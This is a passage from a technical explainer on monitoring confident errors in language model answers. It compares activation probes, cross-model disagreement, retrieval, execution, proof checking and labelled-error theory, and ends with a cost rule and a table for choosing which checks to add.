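On a fifth set, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did separate right answers from wrong ones there, but along a different direction from the one that worked on TruthfulQA.

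Training on several sets helped the instruction-tuned models a great deal and the GPT-2 models hardly at all. Because every GPT-2 model in the study was small and not instruction-tuned, the results can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

Probes carried over even less well between models. A probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself. Probes transferred between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48. Each new model therefore needs a new probe and fresh labels. Those labels should include confident errors, which take time to collect. If 4% of accepted answers are wrong, finding 100 errors means checking about 2,500 answers.

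Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for examining a model's activations. A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, and a monitor that groups answers by meaning works from the resulting text. Each step can lose information the model had about correctness, but neither can add to it. In the mathematics example where a small model's samples agreed on a wrong result, the activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty, so they still gave evidence of a possible error when the agreement among answers did not.

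This ordering applies to the best possible detector at each stage. A real probe has to find the information with limited labels, and a later stage can be easier to use. Liang and colleagues describe an opinion question where the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although the sampled answers all took the same position. Comparing the answers' meanings removed that irrelevant variation.

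The activations may also contain no usable sign of an error, which may be why probes missed many of the errors that models learned from spurious correlations.

### What a second model's disagreement can reveal

Comparing two models' answers exposes errors that only one of them makes. If one model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the other says Canberra, at least one of them is wrong. If both make the same error and say Sydney, the comparison won't reveal it.

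How many errors two models share depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models get 20% of 1,000 questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They are both wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of questions, or 120, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 120, checking for disagreement misses 72 of the first model's 200 errors and catches the other 128. It also flags the 80 questions that only the second model gets wrong.

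That is slightly better than the example monitor, which catches 120 errors and raises 80 false alarms. But how much the second model adds to the monitor depends on how many of the 72 shared errors are among the 80 that the monitor misses. The second model would catch only 8 of those 80 if all the shared errors were among them, and all 80 if none were.

### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% on the second, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed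 a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of that gap, but the vote also counted weaker models equally with the best one.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests whether models are confident in the errors they share. It compares gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. On those questions, an average of at least 84% of gpt-4.1's repeated samples gave the same wrong answer. An uncertainty monitor would tend to miss these errors, and so would a comparison with a second model. However,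 each pair jointly missed only 12 to 15 questions, and some of the reference answers may be wrong, which would make two correct models appear to share an error.

Models can be wrong in more ways when they answer in free form, so their wrong answers should match less often. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found between a Llama and a Qwen model fits this, although their figure also counts questions that the Llama model got right. A rate measured on four-option tests probably overstates how many errors two models would share on open questions.

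Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). In further tests, every model failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of free-response science questions. Voting can't fix these failures, because no model gave a correct answer to vote for. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the mathematics problems, so estimates based on pairs can understate how often all the models fail together. A monitor could still flag some of the shared failures if the models' wrong answers differed.

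The comparison is less clear in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because the same unpredictable outcome enters every forecaster's error.

Operators often choose a second model from another company to make its errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, using probes to judge whether fixed claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8% to just 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from the p₁p₂ term, which depends only on accuracy.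 On average, disagreement between the two probes exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

### Tests of disagreement as an error detector

A second model can check an answer without writing one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the first model's answer and computed

cross-model perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p₂(y_t | x, y_<t) )

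where p₂ is the second model's probability for each of the answer's T tokens. Apart from the exponential, which doesn't change the ranking, this is the length-normalised log-probability with another model's probabilities in it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it had an average AUROC of 0.727, while the first model's own token entropy had 0.595. On trivia questions without source text, the order reversed, with 0.750 for the second model and 0.779 for the first model's entropy.

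Gorbett and Jana also compared it with methods that generate more text. These averages cover pairs in which the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate:

| Score | MMLU | Trivia, no source text | Grade-school mathematics | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 | Second model reads the answer |
| Second model's answer differs | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 | Second model writes an answer |
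| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 | First model writes ten answers, plus comparisons |

The 0.898 is less impressive than it looks because, in one of the mathematics pairs, the second model was right 90% of the time and the first only 37%, so the second model's answers served almost as an answer key. An operator who can run the better model on every question should usually use its answers instead.

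A second model can be useless for detecting errors if it is hardly more accurate than the first. Qwen2.5-7B was only one percentage point more accurate than Mistral-7B on trivia questions with source text, and cross-model perplexity detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. The second model may also give an answer a low probability because of its wording. This may be why LLaMA's log-probabilities hardly beat chance on GPT-3's long passages in Manakul and colleagues' experiments. Multiple-choice answers are less prone to this problem because their wording varies little.

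In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) come closest to the test on accepted answers. They compared how similar a model's samples were to each other with how similar they were to other models' samples. A large gap means that the model's samples agree with each other but not with those of the other models. Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers specifically when the model's own samples agreed. Adding the gap to the ordinary uncertainty score also improved decisions about when to abstain. A second model can therefore help detect some confident errors, at least at this size. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their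 errors.

Two models can agree on a false claim, so a further check has to catch the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and tried to pick out the false ones. A detector had an AUROC of 0.82 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only about 0.65 on datasets it hadn't trained on. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. The best result, an AUROC of 0.90, came from more accurate probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones, rather than from information about how the two models relate.

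Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. A model that agrees that 61 is less than 72, and in a separate question agrees that 61 is more than 72, must be wrong once. If two models both do this, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. The check finds the 6 pairs in which they also accept the true claim. It misses the other 4, in which both models reject the true claim, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

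### Checking against something outside the model

An outside check can catch an error that every available model shares, but only if it runs on that answer. Systems often search for a source only when the model is unsure, as did the agent that skipped popular misquotations. To find confident errors, the operator has to check at least some answers that the uncertainty monitor accepts.

A retrieval check finds documents about the question and compares the answer with them. This requires a search and usually another model call to judge whether the text supports the answer. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, distinguishes whether evidence supports an answer from whether the answer is true. A checker can sometimes establish that an answer follows from a set of accepted evidence, but the documents may contain no support for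 a correct answer or plenty for a false one. If most pages misquote a famous line, a search can return the same misquotation that the model learned. The judging model can also misread a document that contains the right answer. A good source still adds information that agreement among sampled answers lacks, as Manakul and colleagues' test with Wikipedia articles showed.

Running a program shows what it does on particular inputs. This often takes little compute, but someone has to write the tests and isolate the program so that it can't do damage. Tests can also miss errors. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong result for 1900. Nor can execution correct a misread question. In the division example, a model that reads "a third" as 3 can write 3 ÷ ½, run it, and get 6, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong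 answer. If the model also writes the tests, they can contain the same misreading.

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee because it verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from stated definitions and assumptions. Checking a finished proof usually takes far less work than translating the question into a formal language and finding the proof. The main risk is mistranslation. For instance, if the formal version contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof of a wrong answer. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Proof checking also works only for questions that can be stated formally, which excludes most questions about people, places and events.

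### Why labelled errors matter in theory

Probes worked much better with labels than without them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem about a more abstract version of the same issue. K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements that a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector has a list of candidates for K but no indication of which one is correct. It receives the true statements one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses, and can check whether any given statement is in G. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

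Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed from true statements alone if and only if K can be identified from them. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that identifying a set from its members, a classic problem in learning theory, is impossible for most collections of candidate sets.

In a small example of the difficulty, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can produce all of them. The candidates for K are "only statement 1", "only 1 and 2", and so on, plus "all of them". The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, as the detector eventually must in case only statement 1 is true. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the process, then statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector guesses infinitely often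 that it does. At every step, the detector can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet.

The paper's illustration of impossibility doesn't work. The candidates for K are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A detector can identify K by taking the smallest number seen so far, which will eventually be the number whose multiples make up K. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

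Labelled errors remove the difficulty. The adversary must now present every possible statement with a label, true or false. The detector checks whether each false statement is in G, and as soon as it finds one that is, it declares that the model hallucinates. Any false statement the model can produce eventually appears with its label, and the detector never raises an alarm if there are none. This works for every countable collection of candidates.

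The impossibility theorem assumes perfectly accurate labels, statements that are plainly true or false, and unlimited time and computation. It involves no prompts, and the verdict is on the model as a whole. A monitor has to judge a single answer immediately, and some mistakes are acceptable. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a score computed without labelled errors.

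The positive result is equally far from practice. The detector succeeds once someone labels a false statement that the model can produce, so it never has to generalise to a new one. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe trained on 100 errors will recognise another. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Their result supports collecting labelled errors in principle, but the evidence that these errors help a real monitor comes from experiments like those on probes.

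### Choosing which checks to add

An extra check is worth running on accepted answers if the errors it catches save more than the check and its false alarms cost. Let p be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the check flags, f the share of accepted correct answers that it flags, and k its cost per answer. With the costs C_miss and C_FA from the threshold rule, the check pays for itself when

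p·h·C_miss > (1 − p)·f·C_FA + k

In the running example, 80 of 800 accepted answers are wrong, so p is 0.1. Suppose that a search-based check catches 70% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the correct ones, and that the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss. Catching errors reduces the expected loss by 0.70 per answer and false alarms add 0.09, so the check is worth running if running it adds a loss of less than 0.61 per answer. If only 1% of accepted answers were wrong, catching errors would reduce the expected loss by 0.07 and false alarms would add about 0.10, so the check wouldn't be worth running even if running it added no loss of its own.

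The values of h and f should come from the operator's own accepted answers. The table assumes that the check has passed that test.

| Condition | Check to add | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can read activations and has labelled answers, including confident errors, on each topic | A probe, retrained for every new model | Errors on topics missing from the training data, and errors that leave no trace in the activations |
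| Answers are short, and a second model of similar or better accuracy is affordable | The second model's own answer, compared by meaning | Mistakes that both models make |
| Answers are multiple-choice, and writing a second answer costs too much | Cross-model perplexity | Shared mistakes, and most errors if the second model knows no more than the first |
| A trusted, current source covers the topic | Retrieval, including on answers with low uncertainty | Errors in the source, and errors of the judging model |
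| The answer is a program or a calculation | Execution, with tests that someone else wrote | Cases outside the tests, and a misread question |
| The claim has a precise mathematical form | A proof checker, with a person comparing the formal statement with the question | A faulty translation that the person overlooks |
| There are no labels and no outside source | The claim and its opposite, put to the model separately | Errors that the model makes consistently |
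| A mistake would be serious and no automatic check is reliable | Human review of every answer | Errors that the reviewer also makes |
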